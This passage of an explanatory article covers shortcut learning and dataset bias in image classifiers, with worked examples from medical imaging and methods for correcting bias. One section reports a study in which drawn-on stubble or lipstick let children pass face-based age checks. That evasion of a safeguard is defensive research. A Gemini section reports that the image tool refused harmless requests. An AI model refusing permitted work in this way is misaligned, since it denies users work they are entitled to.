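The network did better inside the two hospitals when the hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, but all four unbalanced sets gave lower scores in Indiana than the balanced set. The size of the drop is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The 95% interval for the lowest score, 0.552 to 0.730, overlaps the interval for the balanced set, 0.645 to 0.819.

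Training and using a model in one hospital does not remove the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its inpatient ones without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common among inpatients (41.1% compared with 32.8%). If the hospital moved a scanner between departments, a pneumonia detector that had learned to use these differences could make new errors.

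An external test doesn't always show a drop in performance. Networks trained on one hospital's data did significantly worse at the other hospital, but the differences between how they did at their own hospital and at Indiana were too small to distinguish from chance.

### Cues that pass an external test

Zech and colleagues also describe a cue that could work in every hospital but be of little use for diagnosing new patients. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, in which air outside the lung makes it collapse, by inserting a tube into the chest. X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore often show a tube, which is easier to detect than the collapsed lung. A network that relied on tubes might pass an external test, because doctors elsewhere use them too. In an emergency department, it could miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they have not been treated and so have no tube.

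It therefore helps to ask when a cue appears. A chest tube appears after the diagnosis, so it can't help a doctor make one.

Many COVID-19 detectors developed during the pandemic had both kinds of problem. Research groups often took positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt detectors of this type. Their positive cases were 408 X-rays collected from figures in scientific papers and other web sources, and their negative cases came from NIH's 112,120 X-rays. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers built and examined hundreds of models because chance variation in training can produce different models from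 the same instructions.

The detectors did well on held-out X-rays but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have lungs that look normal, which could have explained the gap. The researchers therefore repeated the evaluation, counting a case as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. It also remained when they used simpler networks.

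They then made counterfactual edits. In one, they took a COVID-19-positive X-ray and a negative one and swapped the corner letters that mark left and right. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Both changes were much larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. A single pair can't show the typical size of the effect, but it shows how strongly a detector can depend on these markers.

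The half of the performance that survived in Spain was not necessarily due to signs of disease. In both collections, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through the body. If either was related to COVID-19 in both places, a detector could use it and still pass the external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That is a reasonable inference, but they did not measure how much of the surviving half depended on such cues.

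A cue can also mislead a doctor even when it is a valid predictor. In an interview with the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave gave the example of a system that judges a patient to be elderly and infers a higher risk of COVID-19. A doctor who had already considered the patient's age would count it twice. If age doubled the odds, the doctor would end up treating it as quadrupling them.

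Better collections can remove particular cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to look for specific cues in COVID-19 X-rays. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative cases in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other cues that the networks weren't built to find.

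### Ink and rulers in pictures of skin

Few people would defend the suspected cues in these X-ray studies as medical evidence. Skin cancer classifiers are harder to judge, because a doctor may have put the cue there for a good reason.

Surgeons and dermatologists sometimes mark suspicious lesions with purple ink. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues tested a classifier approved as a medical device in Europe on images of 130 lesions before and after marking. They also cropped the marked images so that only the lesion remained.

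| Pictures | Melanomas detected, out of 23 | False alarms, out of 107 harmless moles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| With ink, then cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The moles were the same, so the ink almost certainly caused most of the extra false alarms. The AUC fell much less than the false alarms rose, because the ink raised the scores of melanomas as well as moles. If every picture had ink, a higher cut-off would avoid many of the errors. Cropped pictures gave fewer false alarms than uncropped pictures without ink, so the surrounding skin or the size of the lesion in the picture probably affected the classifier too.

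#### Is the ink a fault or a clue?

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that relying on ink may not be dataset bias. If doctors mark the lesions that worry them, ink signals an expert's concern, and a classifier that uses it could be more accurate in practice. Winkler and colleagues marked every lesion, including the harmless ones, so the ink in their experiment carried no information. They showed that the classifier responds to ink, but the harm in a clinic depends on which lesions its doctors mark.

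Their error rates give a rough idea of how much. The table assumes that ink has the same effect on any harmless mole a doctor chooses to mark.

| Harmless moles that doctors mark | Harmless moles that raise a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 100% | 54% |

In a clinic that marks few harmless moles, the ink would cause few false alarms and might help the classifier detect a few more melanomas. We can't estimate how many from the experiment, because the classifier detected only one more of the 23 melanomas when they were marked. In a clinic that marks every lesion before removing it, the classifier would wrongly flag more than half of the harmless moles.

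The comparison also leaves out the classifier's purpose, which is to give a doctor a second opinion. If the doctor marks a mole and the classifier then rates it as dangerous because of the ink, the rating repeats the doctor's own suspicion but looks like independent evidence. Relying on the ink could therefore make the classifier more accurate but less useful to the doctor.

How much information the ink carries also depends on the task. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a classifier that separates two stages of melanoma. Its developers kept pictures with ink and thought the ink was less of a problem because every lesion in the collection needed removal. They still saw a theoretical risk that doctors had outlined the more suspicious-looking lesions.

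The same question applies to rulers in photographs of skin lesions. In 2017, Esteva and colleagues reported a classifier that matched 21 dermatologists at identifying malignant lesions. According to a press report quoted in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on ink. The original paper does not mention the problem, and the press report doesn't explain how the researchers detected it. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* points out that the team did not release its training or test pictures, so nobody else can check.

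Branwen asks whether dermatologists will stop measuring worrying lesions. They probably won't, so the ruler may remain a useful cue in their clinics. But the link between rulers and worrying lesions would no longer hold if people used the same classifier at home. Someone photographing a mole with a phone might include a ruler just to show its size, or leave one out because they didn't know the mole was dangerous.

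#### A trial that would decide it

Branwen proposes using the classifier in several hospitals and following every case until doctors know whether the lesion was benign or malignant. A large drop in accuracy would show that something had gone wrong, though it might not be the ink. The trial could separate the causes with a few additions:

- The staff photograph each lesion before anyone marks or measures it, and again after the doctor has done whatever they normally do.
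- The doctor records how suspicious the lesion looks before seeing the classifier's answer.
- The researchers follow up the lesions that nobody removed, since otherwise they would miss the melanomas that both the doctor and the classifier had overlooked.

They could then compare three sets of predictions: the doctor's alone, the doctor's combined with the classifier's answer for the unmarked picture, and the doctor's combined with its answer for the normal picture. If the normal pictures gave the best results in every hospital, the ink and rulers would be legitimate cues. If the normal pictures added less to the doctor's judgement than the unmarked ones did, the classifier's answer would partly duplicate the doctor's opinion. Results that differed between hospitals would suggest that the cues depend on local habits.

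### Make-up and age checks

Online age checks give users a reason to deliberately change the link between cue and label, which changed by accident in the cases so far.

Many platforms require users to be at least 13, and some estimate age from a picture of the face. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, tested seven models on pictures of children from three collections. They used software to draw stubble, a moustache, lipstick or eye make-up on each face. They kept the drawings crude to imitate what a child could do with a marker or ordinary cosmetics.

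Their main measure was the flip rate, the share of children whom a model correctly judged to be under 13 before the edit but old enough after it. The last column below shows how many of all the children passed, including those who passed without any edit.

| Edit | Flip rate | All children who passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.1% |
| Stubble | 20.8% | 28.8% |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Eye make-up | 4.8% | 13.2% |
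| Moustache | 2.5% | 12.1% |

Stubble more than doubled the share of children who passed, and lipstick also had a clear effect. Eye make-up and moustaches pushed some children over the limit but moved others back below it, so the total hardly changed and the flip rates for these edits are easy to misread. Small changes to a picture can tip a borderline estimate either way. A control edit, such as a dot on the forehead, would show how many flips happen for that reason alone.

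The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. On one collection, stubble flipped 61.4% of the correct answers from MiVOLO, a model built to estimate age and gender, but only 1.4% of those from LLaVA-1.6, a general vision-language model. Eye make-up was also a weakness for MiVOLO, with a flip rate of 22.4% on another collection, but with MetaCLIP2 it mostly made children look younger.

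The effects differed between groups, too. In the collection with the most detailed labels, stubble flipped 24.0% of correct answers for Indian children and 23.7% for Black children, compared with 17.7% for White and 13.9% for East Asian children. The flip rate with lipstick was highest for Black children (11.4%) and lowest for East Asian children (6.1%). Lipstick and eye make-up flipped a larger share of answers for girls than for boys (10.2% and 7.8% with lipstick, 4.8% and 2.4% with eye make-up), but the rates with a moustache were almost the same. An age check meant to protect children would give less protection to the groups with high flip rates.

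A real beard is good evidence that someone is over 13, so a model that uses facial hair to judge age has learned something true. Sarridis and colleagues point out that relying on facial hair is still unsafe, because a child can draw a beard on their face. Accuracy on ordinary pictures cannot reveal this weakness, since few children in them have drawn-on beards.

The researchers also used an image generator to add more realistic features, and the flip rate for beards rose to 36.3%. Part of that increase may have occurred because the generator also made the rest of the face look older, which is a risk with other generated edits too.

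No child in the study wore real make-up, and the researchers did not test a complete age-check system, which might also use information such as account activity. There is some evidence that children try such tricks. Sarridis and colleagues cite a 2026 news story about a child who got past an online check with a fake moustache. Biometric Update's *Basic visual manipulations can fool some FAE, but there's a solution* reports an Internet Matters survey in which 32% of children had got round an age check. But that figure includes entering a false birthday, which is probably much easier than drawing on stubble, so we can learn little from it about how often children fool models by changing their faces.

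### Does dataset bias ruin systems in use?

Branwen argues that if dataset bias were a common and serious problem in practice, people could cite many released systems that it had made useless, instead of repeating a legend about tanks. Branwen also points out that when Torralba and Efros tested classifiers on other collections, accuracy fell, but not to almost zero.

Neither model was useless. The pneumonia network still ranked patients much better than chance in Indiana, and the skin classifier still detected every melanoma when the pictures had ink. But a test score of 0.931 could badly mislead a hospital, and false alarms could lead to patients having harmless moles removed.

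A system can also fail one group badly while remaining useful to most people. In 2015, Google Photos labelled some pictures of Black people as gorillas. Google did not explain the error. Branwen suggests that the training data may have had too few Black faces, or that the loss function may have penalised this mistake no more than any other. Whatever the cause, the error would barely have changed the app's average accuracy.

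Examples are also scarce partly because people often find the failures before a model is in use. The fish classifiers failed in a contest, and the iris classifiers were research projects. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of the COVID-19 detectors was probably "rare or nonexistent", since doctors had laboratory tests and hospitals feared liability. At least one detector, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

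None of these is a released system that failed because of bias, but bias may be one reason so few such systems became fit to release. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, and the paper names shortcut learning as a major reason.

Branwen expects developers to catch many failures before release, when they look at heat maps or try the model on new data. That may well be true of careful teams, and it would help explain why released systems rarely collapse. If so, the good record depends on those checks and offers little reassurance to a team that skips them.

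Failures are harder to count after a model is released. If a hospital removes a harmless mole, the laboratory will report that it was harmless, but the hospital may not connect the classifier's error with the ink. If the classifier misses a melanoma and nobody removes it, the hospital may not learn of the mistake for years. To estimate how often bias harms people, researchers would need a list of the systems in use, including those that work well, and would have to compare each system's answers with what later happened to the patients or users.

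## How to correct the bias, and how corrections fail

Developers can correct dataset bias by changing the training pictures or how the model learns from them. Changing the pictures is usually safer, because no training method can learn from cases missing from the dataset.

### Changing the pictures

The best time to prevent the bias is before anyone takes a photograph. If Dietterich's students had photographed the insects in random order, bubbles and lighting would have varied in much the same way for every class. Developers can randomise the order only if they control the photography, so this method doesn't help with pictures from the web or a hospital's archive.

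Researchers with an existing collection can look for missing groups and try to add them. The iris collections had no men with mascara. Such men are uncommon, but researchers could ask male volunteers to put some on, and photograph everyone with and without it. Mascara would then carry no information about gender. Pairs like these are practical when the cue is easy to add or remove, as make-up, ink and rulers are. They are much less practical for X-rays, because scanning every patient at two hospitals would expose them to extra radiation.

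Cropping needs no new photographs, but it works only if the cue and the object are in different places. It removed nearly all the false alarms in the marked pictures of moles. Irises are harder to crop because lashes overlap them, and the shape of the masked area can reveal make-up unless researchers pair the masks, as Yáñez and colleagues did.

The Waterbirds benchmark shows how much these remedies can achieve. Sagawa and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another. The background matches the bird's habitat in 95% of the 4,795 training pictures. The smallest group, water birds on land, has only 56 pictures.

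Because the pictures are composites, researchers can change how often the background matches the bird. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on each of four versions of the dataset and measured its worst-group accuracy on whole pictures and on birds cut out against plain grey.

| Training pictures | Whole pictures | Cut-out birds |
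|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Cut-out birds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Balancing the backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy on whole pictures from 38.4% to 91.9%. In the bottom row, a network trained on cut-out birds did well on other cut-outs but scored only 75.2% on pictures with backgrounds. Developers who crop the training pictures therefore also have to crop every picture the model receives in use.

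### Reweighting the groups

If nobody can take new pictures, developers can make some of the existing ones count for more in the loss. In the earlier mascara example, men make up 50% of the collection, women with mascara 30% and women without it 20%. To give each group a third of the total weight, the developers divide one third by the group's share:

| Group | Share | Weight per picture | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
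|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men without mascara | 50% | 0.67 | 100% | 60% |
| Women with mascara | 30% | 1.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Women without mascara | 20% | 1.67 | 0% | 60% |

Before reweighting, the odds for a person without mascara were 2.5 to 1 in favour of "man", and an iris cue that is right 60% of the time was too weak to overturn them. Reweighting makes the odds even, so the iris cue now determines the label.

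Worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 60%, but overall accuracy on the original mix falls from 80% to 72%, because mascara is the more accurate cue in that collection. If a share m of women and no men wear mascara where people use the classifier, the reweighted classifier's accuracy is 60% + 20% × m, while the mascara rule's is 50% + 50% × m. Reweighting therefore improves overall accuracy only where fewer than a third of women wear mascara.

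The weights don't help with men who wear mascara, because a weight only multiplies the loss on pictures in the collection, and this collection has none of such men. Mascara therefore still always indicates a woman in the training data.

Even a few men with mascara would change the calculation. If 10 of the 500 men in a collection of 1,000 people wore it, giving the four groups equal weight would count each of those ten men 25 times, and the best classifier would rely on the iris alone. A large network might instead memorise the ten men and still use mascara to classify everybody else.

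#### Editing in the missing group

Software could also draw mascara on photographs of men. Alavi (2026) tested this kind of remedy in *Peel, Don't Whack* by training networks on edited pictures. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 74.1% with ordinary training. It rose to 94.0% with exact background swaps, which are possible because the birds are already cut out, but only to 80.0% with edits by an image generator.

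The generated edits often failed to change the cue. Another model checked them, but across the benchmarks only 14% to 43% of the edits it accepted had replaced the background.

An edit that changes the object can do more damage, because the picture keeps its old label, which is now wrong. Alavi tested this on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as another incidental cue besides the background. When training varied the backgrounds but left the watermarks alone, worst-group accuracy was 93.4%. It fell to 63.4% when 5% of the edits put in the wrong kind of bird. People should therefore check a sample of the edited pictures by hand before training on them.

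### Three training methods

Fixed weights are the simplest correction. Other corrections adjust the weights during training, retrain only part of the network, or work without group labels for the training pictures.

#### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pictures. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

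minimise the largest of L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ,

where L₁ is the average loss in group 1, and so on for all m groups. Every training picture needs a group label.

The training program keeps a weight for each group. At each step it multiplies a group's weight by exp(ηL), where L is that group's current loss and η is a small step size, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. If one group's loss stays 1 higher than another's and η is 0.01, its weight relative to the other's grows about 2.7-fold every 100 steps. In the mascara example, women with mascara are easy to classify, so nearly all the weight would move to the other two groups.

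Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO can fail in large networks. A network that fits every training picture has almost no loss in any group, which leaves group DRO little to improve. They saw this on the CelebA hair-colour task, where blond men are the smallest group. With standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO both had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. A much stronger penalty on large weights kept the networks from fitting every picture, and group DRO's accuracy rose to 86.7%. Ordinary training with a strong penalty reached only 37.8%, so the penalty was not enough on its own.

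Small groups are also easier to memorise. To allow for this, the researchers added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of pictures in the group and C is a constant they tuned. On Waterbirds, this term is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

#### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues started by observing that a biased network may still detect the intended cue. In their Waterbirds experiments, a network scored 38.4% on whole pictures but 94.0% with the backgrounds removed, so it must have learned a lot about birds.

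Most of a classifier turns the picture into a list of numbers, h, called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each label. The researchers train the whole network normally, discard the last layer and train a new one on a small set with equal numbers from each group. The new weights w minimise

loss on the balanced set + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

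The term with λ pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero. Because the rest of the network does not change, retraining takes minutes.

The method can work only if the network has learned the right features. Shah and colleagues found that networks trained on handwritten digits stacked on photographs of vehicles ignored the vehicles. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that a new last layer could identify the vehicle well if the digit matched it in 99% of the training pictures, but less well if the digit always matched.

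Alavi found a more serious failure in networks trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial cues. Retraining only the last layer on edited pictures gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network.

#### Finding the groups from the model's mistakes

Labelling every training picture for a cue can be expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the mistakes of an ordinary network as a substitute. They train it for a short time and collect the training pictures it gets wrong, called the error set. They then train a new network to minimise

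λ × (total loss on the error set) + (total loss on the other pictures).

If the first network learns the mascara rule, its errors are the women without mascara, so nobody has to label make-up. With 50 men and 20 such women, λ = 2.5 gives the two groups equal weight. The classifier uses the iris to classify people without mascara only when λ is between about 1.7 and 3.75. Below that range it still labels all of them men, and above it, it labels them all women.

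Real error sets are more mixed. On the Waterbirds dataset, the error set included 87.5% of the pictures of water birds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the set. That was still 16 times their share of the training pictures.

### Average and worst-group results

The table shows the results that introduced each method, along with Sagawa and colleagues' results for ordinary training and fixed weights.

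| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Fixed weights | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 93.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |

Every method greatly improves worst-group accuracy and lowers average accuracy by 2 to 7 points. The ranking of the methods is much less certain, because the figures come from three papers with different tuning. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% in one paper, 72.6% in another and 74.9% in the third. Later papers often copy such figures. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), for example, takes its Waterbirds and CelebA results for all three methods from earlier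 work.

Newer studies that retrained the methods disagree about the ranking:

- Alavi used one optimiser for everything. Last-layer retraining led on worst-group accuracy in both Waterbirds (92.2%) and CelebA (89.9%), ahead of group DRO (86.3% and 87.6%). Just Train Twice scored 80.6% on Waterbirds but only 49.8% on CelebA, barely above ordinary training.
- *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally beat last-layer retraining, and that two other correction methods usually beat group DRO.
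- *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) used one fixed recipe on Waterbirds. Fixed weights scored 80.6% on the worst group and a simplified form of group DRO scored 79.7%, compared with 76.6% for ordinary training.

Part of the disagreement may come from the number of examples each method received. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on pictures from the validation set, which developers normally use only to choose settings. According to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), the validation set has 133 water birds on land, while the training set used for group DRO has 56. In the reproducibility study, the advantage disappeared when both methods had the same number of examples from small groups.

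Developers can balance groups by discarding pictures from the large ones, repeating pictures from the small ones or giving the small ones more weight in the loss. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* reports that the choice among these methods strongly affects worst-group accuracy but has little effect on average accuracy.

Last-layer retraining is still worth trying early on with a pretrained network, because it takes little compute. A developer should compare it with fixed weights on the actual task, since a lead of a few points on Waterbirds is a poor guide to performance on other tasks.

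### When developers don't know the groups

Just Train Twice needs no group labels for training, but Liu and colleagues used them on the validation set to choose λ and the length of the first training run. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA.

In the mascara example, ordinary training (λ = 1) scores 80% on held-out pictures, while a λ of 2.5 scores 72%. A developer who looks only at the average score will choose λ = 1 and undo the correction.

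The number of labels needed can be small. Liu and colleagues reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation pictures, although half that number gave 76.0%. But someone has to know which cue to label. If the developers of a gender classifier have never thought of mascara, they cannot tell whether the women in the error set have anything in common.

Group labels can also be too coarse. A group called "water birds on land" may be mostly ducks in training and mostly gulls once the model is in use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species made up the small groups in Waterbirds, and most of the methods it tested lost worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues report some evidence that group DRO tolerates imperfect groups, so rough labels are still better than none.

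These methods fail badly when a group has no training pictures. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tested Waterbirds with and without the pictures of birds on mismatched backgrounds. Leaving them out cut worst-group accuracy from 90.7% to 15.1% for last-layer retraining, and from 82.2% to 27.6% for group DRO. The missing men with mascara are the same problem, and fixing it requires new or edited pictures.

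### When a second cue takes over

Correcting for one cue can make errors from another more common. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called UrbanCars to study this. The task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture has two incidental cues, the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each cue matches the type of car in 95% of the training pictures, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of them.

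When Alavi applied Just Train Twice to UrbanCars, the method closed the accuracy gap for unusual backgrounds but widened the gap for unusual objects. Accuracy on pictures with unusual objects was 16.4 points below the average for ordinary pictures.

This can happen without the remaining cue becoming stronger. Suppose a classifier multiplies the odds from three independent cues. The intended cue gives odds of 4 to 1 for the right label. A strong incidental cue gives 6 to 1 for the label it usually accompanies, and a weak one gives 3 to 1. The table shows the combined odds for the right label. The classifier makes an error wherever they are below 1.

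| Picture | No correction | Weak cue removed | Strong cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both incidental cues match | 72 | 24 | 12 |
| Only the weak cue misleads | 8 | 24 | 1.3 |
| Only the strong cue misleads | 2 | 0.67 | 12 |
| Both mislead | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.3 |

Removing the weak cue creates a new error, because that cue helped outweigh the strong one. The classifier gets every group right when the strong cue is removed instead, even though it still uses the weak cue.

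Alavi proves a general version of this for a simple linear model. Correcting for another cue never lowers the accuracy of the worst group, but it can lower the accuracy of others. The work is a single-author preprint that relied heavily on AI tools, including for the proofs, though tests on real networks mostly agreed with its results. In the version of Waterbirds with watermarks, correcting for the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. The same correction raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, and correcting for both cues raised it to 98.2%.

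Li and colleagues found a second, unplanned cue in ImageNet. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently from the carton factories. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every test picture, a standard network's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, which suggests that it had linked the watermark with cartons. Its overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, though some of that fall may have happened because the watermark covered part of each picture.

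A network trained to rely less on texture gained even more on cartons, 52 points. The watermark result is good evidence of a hidden cue, but weaker evidence that correcting for texture made the network rely on that cue more. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per class, so the two networks' gains differ by six cartons. The corrected network's overall accuracy also fell by less than the standard network's.

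### Correcting an image generator

The developers of an image generator have to decide what its pictures should show when the prompt doesn't specify something. They can then train the model further on a balanced set of pictures, improve the captions, or rewrite the user's prompt.

Balanced fine-tuning continues a model's training on a set in which a trait has the desired share, such as equal numbers of male and female engineers. It changes the model, so users do not need to do anything. But developers have to choose a target for each kind of prompt, and a target that suits "an engineer" may be wrong for "an engineer in 1900". The result can also depend on guidance strength, as with the corrected version of Stable Diffusion that drifted from its target when the strength changed.

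Better captions can help when the training pictures are less skewed than the model's output. For example, women made up 25% of the engineers in Stable Diffusion's training pictures, but only about 10% in pictures whose captions had no gender words.

If the developers gave every picture one caption with gender words and one without, women would make up the full 25% of engineers in the pictures with plain captions, and the generator could still learn what "female engineer" means. But recaptioning cannot raise that share above 25%, so it cannot correct a skew in the pictures themselves.

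Prompt rewriting needs no training. The service adds words to some prompts before they reach the generator, for example by changing "an engineer" to "a female engineer". If the generator draws women for 10% of unchanged prompts and 98% of prompts with "female" added, adding the word to about 45% of prompts gives an even split.

That setting is right for only one generator. If the developers later install one that draws 40% women without rewritten prompts, the same rule will produce 66%. Rewriting prompts also can't give a generator a new ability, so adding a time to the prompt won't help one that always draws clocks at 10:10.

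#### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, Google's Gemini app drew people who did not fit the historical setting in the prompt. Gizmodo (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaints that the app refused to draw white people. Google had paused the feature by 22 February, when *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported on the criticism.

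The next day, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world and may want variety when they ask for football players or someone walking a dog. The tuning did not account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

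Skewed training pictures are an unlikely explanation for the soldiers, since few real photographs would show such a scene. An investigator who knew only about dataset bias might have looked for the cause in the training data, when the correction had caused the problem.

Raghavan does not say what the tuning involved. If Google trained the model further on varied pictures, the tuning set may have had too few historical examples, which would be a new dataset bias. If Google rewrote prompts, the rule was too broad, and the generator may have drawn exactly what the rewritten prompt described. Comparing the original and rewritten prompts would show which of these happened.

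The post gives no figures on how often either fault occurred, but its examples suggest a useful test. A correction should change the pictures only when the prompt leaves a person's appearance open, not when the prompt states it ("a white veterinarian with a dog") or the historical setting determines it.

### A checklist for judging a repair

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the research, warns that the usual tests mainly confirm that a model avoids a known cue. They do not establish that it now uses the right one. Before calling a repair done, developers should therefore check more than the original fault:

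- **Count every group.** List each combination of label and cue, including empty ones. With 50 test pictures in a group, a measured accuracy of 90% is uncertain by about 8 points either way.
- **Compare all groups before and after.** Worst-group accuracy can rise while another group gets worse.
- **Keep a final test set.** The pictures used to choose weights, penalties or stopping times cannot also provide a fair final score.
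- **Try a simple alternative.** Fixed weights, with the same amount of tuning, show whether a more complicated method is worth using.
- **Repeat the counterfactual edits.** Change the original cue, then other likely cues, and record the probabilities as well as the labels.
- **Estimate accuracy where people will use the model.** Weight each group by its expected share there, and decide whether any loss of average accuracy is acceptable.
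- **Test a generator with different kinds of prompt.** Include open, specific and historical requests at several guidance strengths, and count refusals as well as wrong pictures.
- **Test again after each change.** A new model, camera, clinic or rewriting rule can bring back the old fault or turn the correction into a new one.
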